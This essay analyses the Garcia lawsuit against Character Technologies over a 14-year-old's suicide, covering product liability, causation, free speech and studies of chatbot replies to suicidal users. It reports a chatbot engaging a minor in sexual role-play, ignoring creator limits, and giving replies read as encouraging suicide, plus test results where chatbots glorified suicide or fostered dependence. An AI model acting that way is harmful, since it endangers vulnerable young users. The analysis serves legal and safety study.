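The tests can't show how often Characters engaged in sexual exchanges, because the testers chose what to type and the lawyers chose what to publish. By their own account, some Characters began the exchanges, while others joined in after the tester flirted. One of the two published transcripts opens with a suggestive greeting that a user may have written, so it is weaker evidence of what the LLM would start on its own. Clean Talker behaved differently in two chats with the same instructions, so one chat doesn't reliably predict the next.

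Another problem with the tests of instructions is that Character Technologies already told creators that a conversation could outweigh what they had written. The Maggie Lawson Character obeyed the user instead of its creator, which many users would want. The Beth Dutton example is more worrying because the instruction limited sexual behavior and the account belonged to a supposed child.

Neither tester used Sewell's version of the app. Given the reported changes to the filter, the August test probably ran on a stricter version, which makes its results worse for the company. A convincing study would have repeated the same scripts many times, on teenage and adult accounts, with the 2023 version of the LLM, which only Character Technologies could have supplied.

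### The safer designs proposed

A plaintiff who calls a design defective usually has to answer an obvious question: what should the maker have done instead? Garcia's lawyers gave two overlapping lists, and claimed that safer designs would add little or nothing to the cost of production. For the Characters' behavior and the look of the app, they proposed that the company:

- stop Characters from using "I", "me" and "mine"
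- make the chat window look less like a messaging app, and remove the typing dots
- remove "um", pauses, expressions of emotion and personal opinions
- offer no speech, particularly in voices that sound like real people
- stop Characters from telling personal anecdotes that imply a life in the real world, and have them identify themselves as AI when asked
- make disclaimers more prominent.

For access and supervision, they proposed that it:

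- restrict the app, or at least its explicit material, to adults
- require a paid subscription as a way of keeping children out
- give proper warnings and stop marketing the app as safe for 12-year-olds
- provide parental controls and an easy way to report harm
- set defaults that protect privacy and young users.

Some of these changes would have made very little difference to an adult who enjoyed the app. Others would have ended the app in its existing form, since a Character that can't say "I" or express an opinion can hardly play anyone. According to Calvert, Character Technologies objected in its motion to dismiss that Garcia was seeking changes that would fundamentally alter how its Characters interact with users. This objection has some merit for the ban on pronouns but almost none for parental controls.

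Not all of the proposals would have protected Sewell. A paywall might not have stopped him, since he paid for a subscription with his snack money. An adults-only rule with a real age check probably would have stopped him, at least for a while.

Neither list includes a specific response to talk of suicide. But among the remedies for unjust enrichment, the lawyers proposed filters that would detect users' messages about self-harm before the LLM could respond and block harmful replies before users could see them. In 2025 Garcia told the senators that the companies could have built in "crisis protocols".

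### Was Character.AI a product?

In Florida, strict liability applies only to defective products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was not a product. If a court had agreed, Garcia would have lost her two strict liability claims, which did not require her to prove carelessness, but she could still have pursued her other claims.

Florida took its rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. A later edition defines products as tangible goods sold for use or consumption, and also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way.

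Garcia's lawyers argued that the app met this test because the company distributed identical copies to millions of people through app stores. They also quoted an interview in which Shazeer described the company as "product first". In a passage Calvert quotes, Character Technologies answered that product liability law does not cover "a service like Character.AI" or "intangible content and ideas". Garcia's side called this an all-or-nothing approach and argued that the app could have features of both a service and a product.

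The company had strong support on the second point, because courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. Conway cited two cases in which courts rejected strict liability for what games expressed. In one, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the other concerned the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Courts usually separate an object from what it communicates. Under this approach, a publisher has sold a defective product if it prints a cookbook in poisonous ink, but not if its novel gives a reader a terrible idea.

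Software makes that separation difficult, and courts had split over social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider features such as its recommendation algorithms. The same year, the federal judge handling a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction examined the alleged defects one by one. The judge found that faults in how the platforms functioned could be compared to faults in physical goods, and could support product liability claims, because they did not concern ideas or content.

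Conway found the same approach in *Brookes v. Lyft*. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who said the company's app was defective because it distracted the driver. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that the app was a product for this claim, which arose from the app itself and not from any ideas or expressions in it. Conway also cited a recommendation in a lawsuit against the dating app Grindr, which treated the lack of age detection as a design choice. That recommendation carries little weight because the parties ended the lawsuit before the judge adopted it.

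She then sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the missing age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms, and the lack of a way to exclude indecent material as design. She ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

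Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product, but only for some of the claims. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, includes that limit. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, left it out and announced that "Character.AI's LLM is a product", which is broader than her ruling on the app.

The ruling is also in tension with another part of her order. Conway was not prepared to hold that the LLM's output is speech, yet she excluded "ideas or expressions" in the app from product liability. Garcia's lawyers had argued both issues, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). If an LLM's replies express nobody's ideas, there is much less reason to exclude them from product liability. Conway did not address this connection.

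### One reply about suicide

When Sewell expressed doubts about a suicide plan, the Daenerys Character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The reply is a hard case for Conway's distinction, and Garcia's lawyers could have based a claim on it in several ways.

They could have argued that the Character's words encouraged Setzer to die. That complaint is about what the Character expressed, so it falls outside product liability under Conway's ruling.

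They could have argued instead that the app lacked any mechanism to respond when a child wrote about suicide, for example by interrupting the role-play and showing a crisis line. Tech Justice Law describes the case partly in these terms, saying the system "failed to activate meaningful safety safeguards". Such a missing feature, like a missing age check, probably counts as a design fault. But the company could reply that a safety filter works by evaluating content, so a court would have to decide which words it should have caught.

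A third argument would be that the company trained its LLM on harmful material and built it to keep users engaged, which made such a reply foreseeable. The lawyers made a version of this claim when they wrote that a child might mention suicide and then try to change the subject, while the Character kept bringing it up. Training is plainly part of an LLM's design, but the fault shows only in the words the LLM produces, so this argument falls almost exactly on Conway's line.

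Conway wrote in the order that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which favors Garcia on all of this. But if that were enough, every harmful reply would be a design defect, because an LLM's design makes possible everything it writes. The exception for ideas would then have no effect. At the other extreme, a court could exclude any harm that reached Sewell through words, but that would leave little of the case, since typing dots and a weak age check hurt nobody by themselves.

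A workable test might be whether the lawyers could describe the fault without relying on the particular reply. The missing crisis response passes this test, but the complaint about the words themselves does not. *Brookes* offers limited help because a distracting app endangers a driver whatever its messages mean, whereas Sewell responded to what the Character's messages meant to him.

Conway's distinction gave Garcia's lawyers good reason to describe the technology in more detail, and their next complaint did so, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). But Conway never ruled on how the distinction applied to a single message.

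### Other chatbots and other courts

Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and lawyers disagreed about how much it would matter. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would lead to more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Winston & Strawn wrote that decisions on whether AI applications are products were "starting to trickle in".

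The closest comparison was *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a Texas lawsuit about the same app, which the same lawyers filed in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors. It could have tested Conway's distinction in another state. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss that suit too, and the judge had not ruled when the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed the subject in mid-2025 in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

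## Whether the chatbot caused the death

To win on negligence, Garcia would have had to prove that Character Technologies owed her son a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused his death. Proving causation meant showing both that the failure in fact contributed to his death and that it was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the death for the law to hold the company responsible. Her strict liability claims did not depend on a duty of care, but they also required proof of causation.

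In May 2025 Conway ruled that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty. No court ever decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

### The duty of care

In Florida, people are not ordinarily liable for another person's suicide, because they usually have no legal duty to prevent it. In her order, Conway takes this rule and its main exception from *Surloff v. Regions Bank*, a 2015 appeals decision. Under the exception, a defendant can assume such a duty by taking custody and control of the other person, as a hospital does when it admits a patient. She also cites a decision explaining that the hospital's duty comes solely from the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain him.

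Garcia proposed other sources of duty in her first complaint. She argued that the company had formed a special relationship with children by deliberately targeting them. She also argued that, because it charged for the app, it owed young customers the care that a business owes to people it invites onto its premises.

Her lawyers later conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of Sewell. They relied instead on the company's control over the app, but Conway noted that they cited no legal authority for treating that control as sufficient. Character Technologies could have monitored a conversation or cut it off, but unlike a hospital with a patient in its custody, it could not have kept Sewell safe in his own home.

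Conway found a duty on a different basis, the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). In that case, about a man whose trenching machine struck a buried power cable, the court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others, which it called a "zone of risk". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Conway wrote that Garcia's complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the app's dangers, and that by releasing it they had created a foreseeable risk they could control. They therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or ensure sufficient precautions against it.

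The two rules are compatible if *Surloff* protects a person who merely fails to stop a suicide and *McCain* applies to a person who helps create the danger. Conway did not say this explicitly, and the defendants could have objected on appeal that her approach leaves little of the suicide rule. Many ordinary activities, such as collecting debts or expelling students, foreseeably cause distress, and a court would hesitate to impose a duty to prevent suicide on everyone who does them.

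Conway also described the risk in very general terms. The early warning she recounts most fully came from Google employees, who worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to an LLM's text, a less specific risk than suicide. Under *McCain*, a general threat of harm is enough to create a duty, but proximate cause concerns the particular injury that occurred.

### Suicide as an intervening act

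An intervening act is something that happens after the defendant's conduct and helps cause the injury. Under Florida's general negligence rules, it breaks the chain of legal causation only if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

American courts have traditionally been stricter about suicide, which they have tended to treat as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. The two main exceptions are when the defendant's wrong left the person unable to understand or control what he was doing, and when the defendant already had a duty to guard against suicide. The Florida decisions that Conway cites treat the issue as a question of duty, so a claim against a defendant who did not have custody of the person usually fails before anyone argues about causation.

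Conway's finding of a duty would have made this defense harder, but the defendants could still have raised it. They might have argued that the foreseeable danger was excessive attachment or exposure to sexual material, and that suicide was a separate decision. Garcia could have answered that Sewell had written about suicide on the app since at least September 2023. But she would have had difficulty showing what the company knew, since nothing public suggests that an employee read those messages.

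Her lawyers also alleged that Sewell was too immature to understand that Daenerys was not real. That allegation is relevant to the exception for an impaired state of mind but does not satisfy it, since a person can believe that Daenerys is real and still control his actions. His age would probably have mattered more to a jury, which might not have seen a 14-year-old's suicide as a free and informed choice.

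### From dependence to the last exchange

The usual test of cause in fact is whether the death would have happened "but for" the defendant's wrong. The wrong need not be the only cause, but it must have contributed substantially.

In this case the comparison depends on the alleged fault. If the fault was letting minors use the app, jurors would have had to imagine Sewell's life without Character.AI. If it was the lack of a crisis response, they would have had to imagine Sewell just as attached to the Daenerys chatbot, but on an app that interrupted the role-play when he mentioned suicide. Garcia might have persuaded them on one comparison and not the other.

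Garcia alleges that Sewell came to depend on the app, lost sleep over it, became depressed, suffered when he was cut off from it, and finally acted on the Character's last reply. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Setzer's dependence on the chatbot is the best-documented possible link to his death. He described it in his journal, spent his snack money on the subscription, and tried to reach the app on other devices when his parents took his phone. His therapist did not know about the app, so no clinician assessed the dependence.

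The public evidence that Setzer lost sleep is mainly one long session followed by a demerit for falling asleep in class. The company's logs could have shown how late he was awake on all other school nights.

The link between the app and his declining mental health is the hardest to establish. By May or June 2023, within about two months of his alleged first use, his parents noticed that he was withdrawing. The app may have been harming him, but the timing would also fit if he was already struggling and found comfort in it. In his first months on the app, he told a therapist chatbot that no one loved or liked him.

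*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents that the defendants could have cited as some support for the second possibility. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This finding is about a group, and Sewell may have been an exception. He may also have been unhappy before he started using the app and then become worse because of it.

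Separation from the app is easier to connect with his distress, because on the day he lost his phone he wrote about how much it hurt to think of Dany. But the school had also put him on probation that day, and he had lost whatever else he used the phone for.

Setzer probably already intended to kill himself by the time of the last exchange, judging by the web searches police found. Garcia would have needed to show that a different reply, or no reply, would probably have stopped or delayed him. Her best evidence may be an earlier conversation in which he told the Character, "I won't. Just for you, Dany," and said he would keep living. This suggests that the Character's words could affect what he did. The company could have used the same message to argue that the Character had helped to keep him alive.

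ABA Journal quotes more of the ambiguous exchange about a suicide plan, from screenshots in the lawsuit. The chatbot asked Sewell whether he had "actually been considering suicide" and promised not to hate him for the answer. When he said he feared a painful death, it began its reply with "Don't talk that way" before the double negative that Garcia's lawyers read as encouragement. That opening makes it more likely that the reply was a garbled attempt to dissuade him, but Sewell may still have taken it as encouragement.

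### Other possible causes

The defendants could have offered several other explanations for the death: Sewell's anxiety and mood disorder, his trouble at school, the loss of his phone, and his access to a gun. Some of these may have been consequences of his use of the app. His school trouble, for example, was part of the chain of causes Garcia alleged if late nights on Character.AI left him exhausted, but a competing explanation if he was exhausted or unhappy for other reasons.

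His parents' decision to take his phone complicates the argument for both sides. He might not have been in such distress that week if they had not taken it. But they took it in response to his worsening behavior, and if the app had made him dependent, distress at losing access to it was predictable. Garcia's lawyers could argue that an ordinary parental punishment should not be dangerous to a child.

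Access to a firearm probably affected whether Sewell survived. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) lists limiting access to lethal means as part of safety planning, an intervention for people in suicidal crises. The police concluded that Sewell's stepfather had stored the gun lawfully, but Sewell might still have lived if he had been unable to reach it.

None of this would have automatically defeated Garcia's claim, because a death can have several "but for" causes. If a speeding driver skids on ice and hits someone, the collision may have required both the speed and the ice, but the driver is still responsible for speeding. A victim's vulnerability also doesn't excuse a defendant who makes an existing condition worse. Garcia had to prove that her son probably would have lived if the company had acted properly, not that a healthy, contented boy would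 have died after the same conversations.

### The evidence a trial would have needed

Expert witnesses would have had to address both general causation, whether a companion chatbot can contribute to suicide in young people, and specific causation, whether this one contributed to Sewell's death. In federal court, the judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the opinion.

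A psychiatrist could have attempted a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew them. Medical and school records from before April 2023 would have been especially useful, because without them nobody can tell how much Setzer changed after he began using the app. The psychiatrist would also have needed the complete, timestamped chats to compare with Setzer's sleep, demerits, therapy sessions and journal.

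Engineers could have examined whether Character.AI's systems detected Setzer's messages about suicide and how they responded. They could also have rerun the important conversations many times on the original LLM to see whether the harmful replies were typical or rare. Internal records might have shown whether the company knew that other young users were discussing self-harm, which is relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable.

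Each proposed safeguard would have needed its own evidence. A crisis hotline message, for instance, might not have helped. One Character had suggested a hotline in September 2023, and Sewell replied that it didn't understand. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none had used one, and some found the referral distressing.

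An alert to his parents is a more promising alternative. They had already responded to the problems they could see by finding him a tutor and a therapist. If they had read even one of his messages about suicide, they would very likely have told the therapist and might have tried to remove the gun.

James Gatto, a technology lawyer with no stated role in the case, told ABA Journal that results could differ from one death to another, depending on whether there was "a user issue" and whether there were safeguards.

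### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

Researchers have mostly studied general causation by posing as distressed users and grading the replies. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented 10 therapy and companion bots with the stories of three fictional teenagers. One girl wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". According to Zuromski and colleagues, 30% of the bots (which would be three) supported her wish. The sample is tiny, but her wording is close to Sewell's talk of "coming home", and some of the bots evidently missed that it could mean suicide.

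*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of Character.AI character in mid-2026, along with the companion app Replika and four general chatbots. The researchers used an LLM to play six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second LLM marked harmful behavior by the chatbots, such as glorifying suicide, supplying methods or discouraging contact with other people.

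| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful instances per conversation, against 5.0 for the general chatbots. Grok, a general chatbot, did about as badly as a companion app.

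These large gaps are good evidence that some products respond much more safely than others, and that safer responses were technically possible by 2026. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on one LLM's judgments, and the six experts reviewed the scoring guide's definitions rather than the scores.

In the tests, the "Best Friend" Character averaged 10.6 harmful instances when the user had suicidal thoughts and 21.2 when the user was explicitly planning suicide. By contrast, in Barron's account of Sewell's messages, the Daenerys Character tended to discourage suicide when he named it and to encourage him when he spoke in the language of their story. The LLM had changed since 2023, so the tests cannot replace the missing logs.

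*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined indirect language more closely. Working with 12 clinicians, the researchers ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, none of which was a companion app. In half of them, they told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

The instructions reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases, with or without the instructions. When a simulated teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instructions and by 1.6 points with them.

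This suggests that a company can curb a chatbot's romantic or possessive behavior fairly easily, but that even much newer LLMs still struggle to recognize a veiled reference to suicide. In Garcia's case, that would favor design claims about the relationship with Daenerys over a claim that the LLM should have understood what Setzer meant by "home". The study is limited because an LLM played the teenagers and no adolescents checked whether they sounded real.

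All three studies measure chatbots' replies but not what happens to the people who receive them. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective studies, which follow people over time, on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk. They also cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those reports are no better or worse as evidence of cause than reports of harm, because the students could not know what they would have done without it.

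Some of this research also cites Sewell's death as a reason for concern. Zuromski and colleagues describe a chatbot that discussed suicide at length with a 14-year-old without encouraging him to speak to professionals or his family. They do not mention the other Character that suggested he contact family, friends or a hotline. A court could not treat such a summary as independent support for Garcia's allegations.

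### Loneliness, well-being and the limits of group studies

Nagata and colleagues discuss a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures depend on what the adolescents remembered and how they understood the replies. The reviewers concluded that current evidence does not suggest that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behavior.

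Other surveys measure mood and chatbot use at the same time. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children in one survey used chatbots for homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious, and that how they used them was linked to their mental health. If heavy users are lonelier, chatbots may have made them lonely, lonely children may have sought out chatbots, or trouble at home or school may have led to both. A single survey would show the same pattern in each case.

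*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being.

The effects were small. Initial engagement one standard deviation higher was associated, through continued use, with later well-being only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured continued use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of the three is uncertain. Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment cannot recover everything the missing people would have reported.

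An experiment can settle the direction of causation by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used Replika for three weeks with a control group that played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among the 183 participants. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

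In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a chatbot for four weeks. They became slightly less lonely but socialized less and grew more emotionally dependent on it. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of the changes in loneliness and socializing, such as holidays or the season.

Neither experiment tested anything like ten months of romantic role-play by a 14-year-old. Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, there would have been a 98% chance of seeing no such case in the Replika trial, even if all 183 participants had used it.

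*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases of psychiatric harm reported in the media. The reports named ChatGPT and Character.AI most often. But reporters look for harm, and popular products will appear often in their stories even if they are no more dangerous than others. Nobody can calculate a chatbot's risk from these cases without knowing how many people used it safely.

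Even a reliable figure for the risk would not show whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. If companion chatbots raised suicide deaths among teenage users from two to three per 100,000, about one in three of those deaths would be due to the chatbots. If nothing else were known about a user who died, the chatbot would probably not have been the cause. But a great deal is known about Sewell, including his journal, his attempts to get back to the app and his last messages, and this evidence could put the probability in his case well above or below one in three.

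## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims even if everything she alleged was true, including her account of what caused Sewell's death. The amendment restricts the government, but it can also apply when one private party sues another. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, American courts have treated damages for someone's words as a government restriction on speech because a court orders the payment.

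### The company's argument

Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive what the Characters wrote, not on its own right to speak or on a claim that an LLM has rights. In its motion to dismiss, quoted by Law360, it said that meeting Garcia's demands would stop millions of people from exercising their right to "engage in and receive protected speech". In a later brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, it said listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source".

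By relying on its users' right to receive speech, Character.AI did not have to explain who was speaking when a Character wrote to Sewell. The argument also had good precedent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the Court did not need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send the material, because Americans had a right to receive it.

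The argument is also practical, because a company that had to pay damages whenever a vulnerable user reacted badly to a story would probably make its stories milder for everyone, including the many adults who enjoy dark or romantic fiction without harm. A federal court in Texas gave a similar reason in 1997 when it rejected a claim against a record company, warning that a duty to police recordings would leave "only the most bland, least controversial music".

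Courts had repeatedly turned away families who blamed a death on entertainment. According to Courthouse News, Character Technologies cited suits that linked suicides to Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and to the game Dungeons & Dragons. Four precedents were especially relevant:

- ***Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System*** (1979) has some of the closest facts. The plaintiffs said a boy had become addicted to violence on television and then copied it. A federal court in Florida refused to make broadcasters responsible, and said the public's access to programs should not depend on people who are "particularly sensitive or insensitive".
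- ***Watters v. TSR*** (1989) was the Dungeons & Dragons case. A mother blamed the game for her son's suicide, and the trial court held that the First Amendment protects such publications even if they merely entertain. The appeals court also ruled for the publisher, but under Kentucky's law of negligence.
- ***James v. Meow Media*** (2002) followed a school shooting in Paducah, Kentucky. The parents of three murdered girls sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that the gunman had used. They lost mainly under state law, though the appeals court also warned that holding the companies liable would raise First Amendment problems.
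- ***Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*** (2011) was not about a death. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and that a player's ability to influence the story does not change this.

These cases gave the company a strong starting point, but none of them involved a work that replied to the person using it. A television network sends the same program to everyone without knowing about each viewer, while the Daenerys Character generated its messages for Sewell alone, in a conversation where he had talked about killing himself.

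Human speech that encourages suicide is not always protected either. A Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his suicide. The state's highest court rejected her free-speech defense in 2019. Carter's case differs from Garcia's because Carter knew what she was urging him to do, but it shows that classifying the chatbot's messages as speech would not have settled whether the company was liable for them.

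### Garcia's answer

Garcia's lawyers replied in March 2025 that a Character's messages were not speech. They called them "probabilistic computations" and compared the LLM to a parrot, which produces words without understanding them. They accused the company of trying to extend the First Amendment from "expressions of human volition" to the output of a system whose makers could not examine, let alone control, many of the functions that produced it. On this view, the Character's message "please do my sweet king" was not anyone's expression, because no person had decided to say it.

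The lawyers also answered the argument about listeners by saying that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that none of the defendants claimed the words as their own. *Lamont* does not directly contradict this, because people working for a foreign government had written the propaganda and meant something by it, whatever rights the government itself had.

TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia that compared the First Amendment to copyright law, which does not protect material that no human created. The comparison has limits, because copyright exists mainly to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. For instance, nobody can copyright a fact, but a law against publishing it would still raise a free-speech problem.

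TLPC also argued, more modestly, that the court needed evidence before it could decide how the First Amendment applied, and that a motion to dismiss came too early for that decision.

Garcia's lawyers had fallback arguments in case the court treated the output as speech. They said the First Amendment does not protect obscene messages to a child or speech that furthers harmful conduct, and that some of the alleged faults, such as the missing age checks, did not involve any message. They also argued that the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech for an important purpose if it does not restrict much more than it needs to.

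Garcia's fallback arguments soon became stronger. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The decision would not have covered every conversation on Character.AI, but it would have helped Garcia argue that the company could keep sexual material from a 14-year-old without violating adults' rights.

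In their amended complaint, Garcia's lawyers blamed the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell", and alleged that the defendants controlled all the Characters. Four months later, they told the court that no human controlled the output. They could reconcile the two positions by saying that the company controlled the design of the LLM but not each reply. But calling the messages the defendants' own words still made it harder to argue that the messages were nobody's speech.

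### What Conway decided

In the May 2025 order, Conway first considered whether the company could rely on its users' rights. People normally cannot go to court over someone else's rights unless they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders the person from protecting their own interests. Courts often relax these conditions for sellers. Conway cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. The vendor could assert the rights of the young men who wanted to buy beer.

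The judge saw Character Technologies as being in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict its distribution of the app, so she allowed it to assert its users' First Amendment rights. She did not find that users had a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", although The Independent reported that she had. She called the right "purported", and whether users had it depended on whether the output was speech.

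On that second question, the company mainly compared talking with a Character to talking with a computer-controlled character in a video game, or with other people on social media. The Supreme Court had given First Amendment protection to both games and social media. Conway responded that the company had to show *how* its product resembled them. In *Brown*, the Court had explained what makes games expressive. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state limits on how social media companies moderate posts, it had explained that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be expressive too. Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

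This was a demanding standard for an app full of fiction. A conversation with Daenerys has characters, dialogue and some plot, which are among the features the Court listed in *Brown*. The important difference is probably that people write the dialogue in an ordinary video game. Conway did not say this explicitly, but the rest of her reasoning suggests it.

Conway next considered a test that Garcia's lawyers had proposed, which asks whether someone intended to convey a message. Courts use it for conduct, such as burning a flag, and Character.AI objected that it does not apply to words. Conway agreed that the test was designed for conduct. But she reasoned that because it determines whether an act is enough like speech to deserve protection, speech itself must be expressive.

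To decide whether an LLM's output is expressive, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which compared two ways a social media company might remove posts. In the first, the company writes an algorithm to delete posts that support a particular position, and the algorithm carries out a choice that people have made. In the second, the company's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and an LLM decides which posts are hateful. Barrett left open whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case "at this stage of the litigation".

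The judge concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She left the question open because the company had not yet persuaded her to end the case. She cited another judge in her district who had declined to dismiss claims on an unsettled point of law while a case was "in its infancy". Character Technologies could have raised the defense again later, with evidence of how its employees had trained the LLM and what they wanted it to write.

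People on both sides sometimes described the ruling too broadly. Garcia told the senators that the court had "so far rejected" the company's First Amendment arguments, although Conway had accepted its argument about users' rights. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned of the consequences of "holding that LLM output is not speech". *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticizes the ruling but describes it more precisely, saying that under Conway's decision the answer "might be no".

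Conway left the question open, which still hurt Character.AI. She did not examine which claims would survive if the output were speech, and the company had to continue with discovery.

### The criticism and the replies

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the fullest criticism, argues that people make expressive choices on both sides of a chatbot conversation. Developers choose the training material and reward the kinds of reply they want, while users steer the conversation with each message. Courts have also protected the process of making speech, and FIRE quotes a federal appeals court that saw no constitutional distinction between writing or painting and the resulting essay or artwork.

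FIRE also compares Sewell's chats to interactive fan fiction and to a conversation with an actor dressed as Daenerys. The comparison is convincing for ordinary role-play, and it supplies much of the explanation that Conway found missing from the company's argument. It works less well for the conversations about suicide. If an actor stayed in character while a child talked about killing himself, and then urged him on, few people would think playing a character was enough to make the actor's words protected speech.

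FIRE faults Judge Conway for ignoring the developers' right to express themselves, but concedes in a footnote that the defendants had raised only the rights of users. This criticism therefore applies more to how the company argued its case than to the judge's ruling.

FIRE's objection to the use of Barrett's opinion is stronger. Barrett wrote only for herself, about a situation that was not before the Court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might be different". She was also discussing the removal of other people's posts, while a Character generates new text. Her questions are a good reason for caution, but they don't help much in deciding whether a fictional conversation is expressive.

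Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), made a more limited argument. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) took no position on who should win. They said that protecting chatbot output as speech would not rule out all liability arising from chatbots or determine how strictly courts should review restrictions on them.

CDT and EFF used an early chatbot, ELIZA, to show that a program can express its maker's choices even when the maker cannot predict its output. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote rules for how ELIZA should respond to certain words. If a user mentioned "my mother", for example, it asked about other family members. Weizenbaum could not have known everything ELIZA would write, because it often reused the user's words. This weakens the argument that unpredictable output cannot be speech.

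But Weizenbaum wrote the rules himself, and an LLM's developers do not write comparable rules for each reply. Their influence over what a chatbot says varies. CDT and EFF cite reports that programmers had instructed X Corp.'s chatbot to emphasize claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. If so, the programmers chose the message. A company that trains its Characters to be affectionate chooses a manner, which is different from choosing to tell a boy to come home "right now". A court could reasonably treat the X Corp. chatbot's claims as the developer's speech but hesitate to treat the Character's message to the boy that way.

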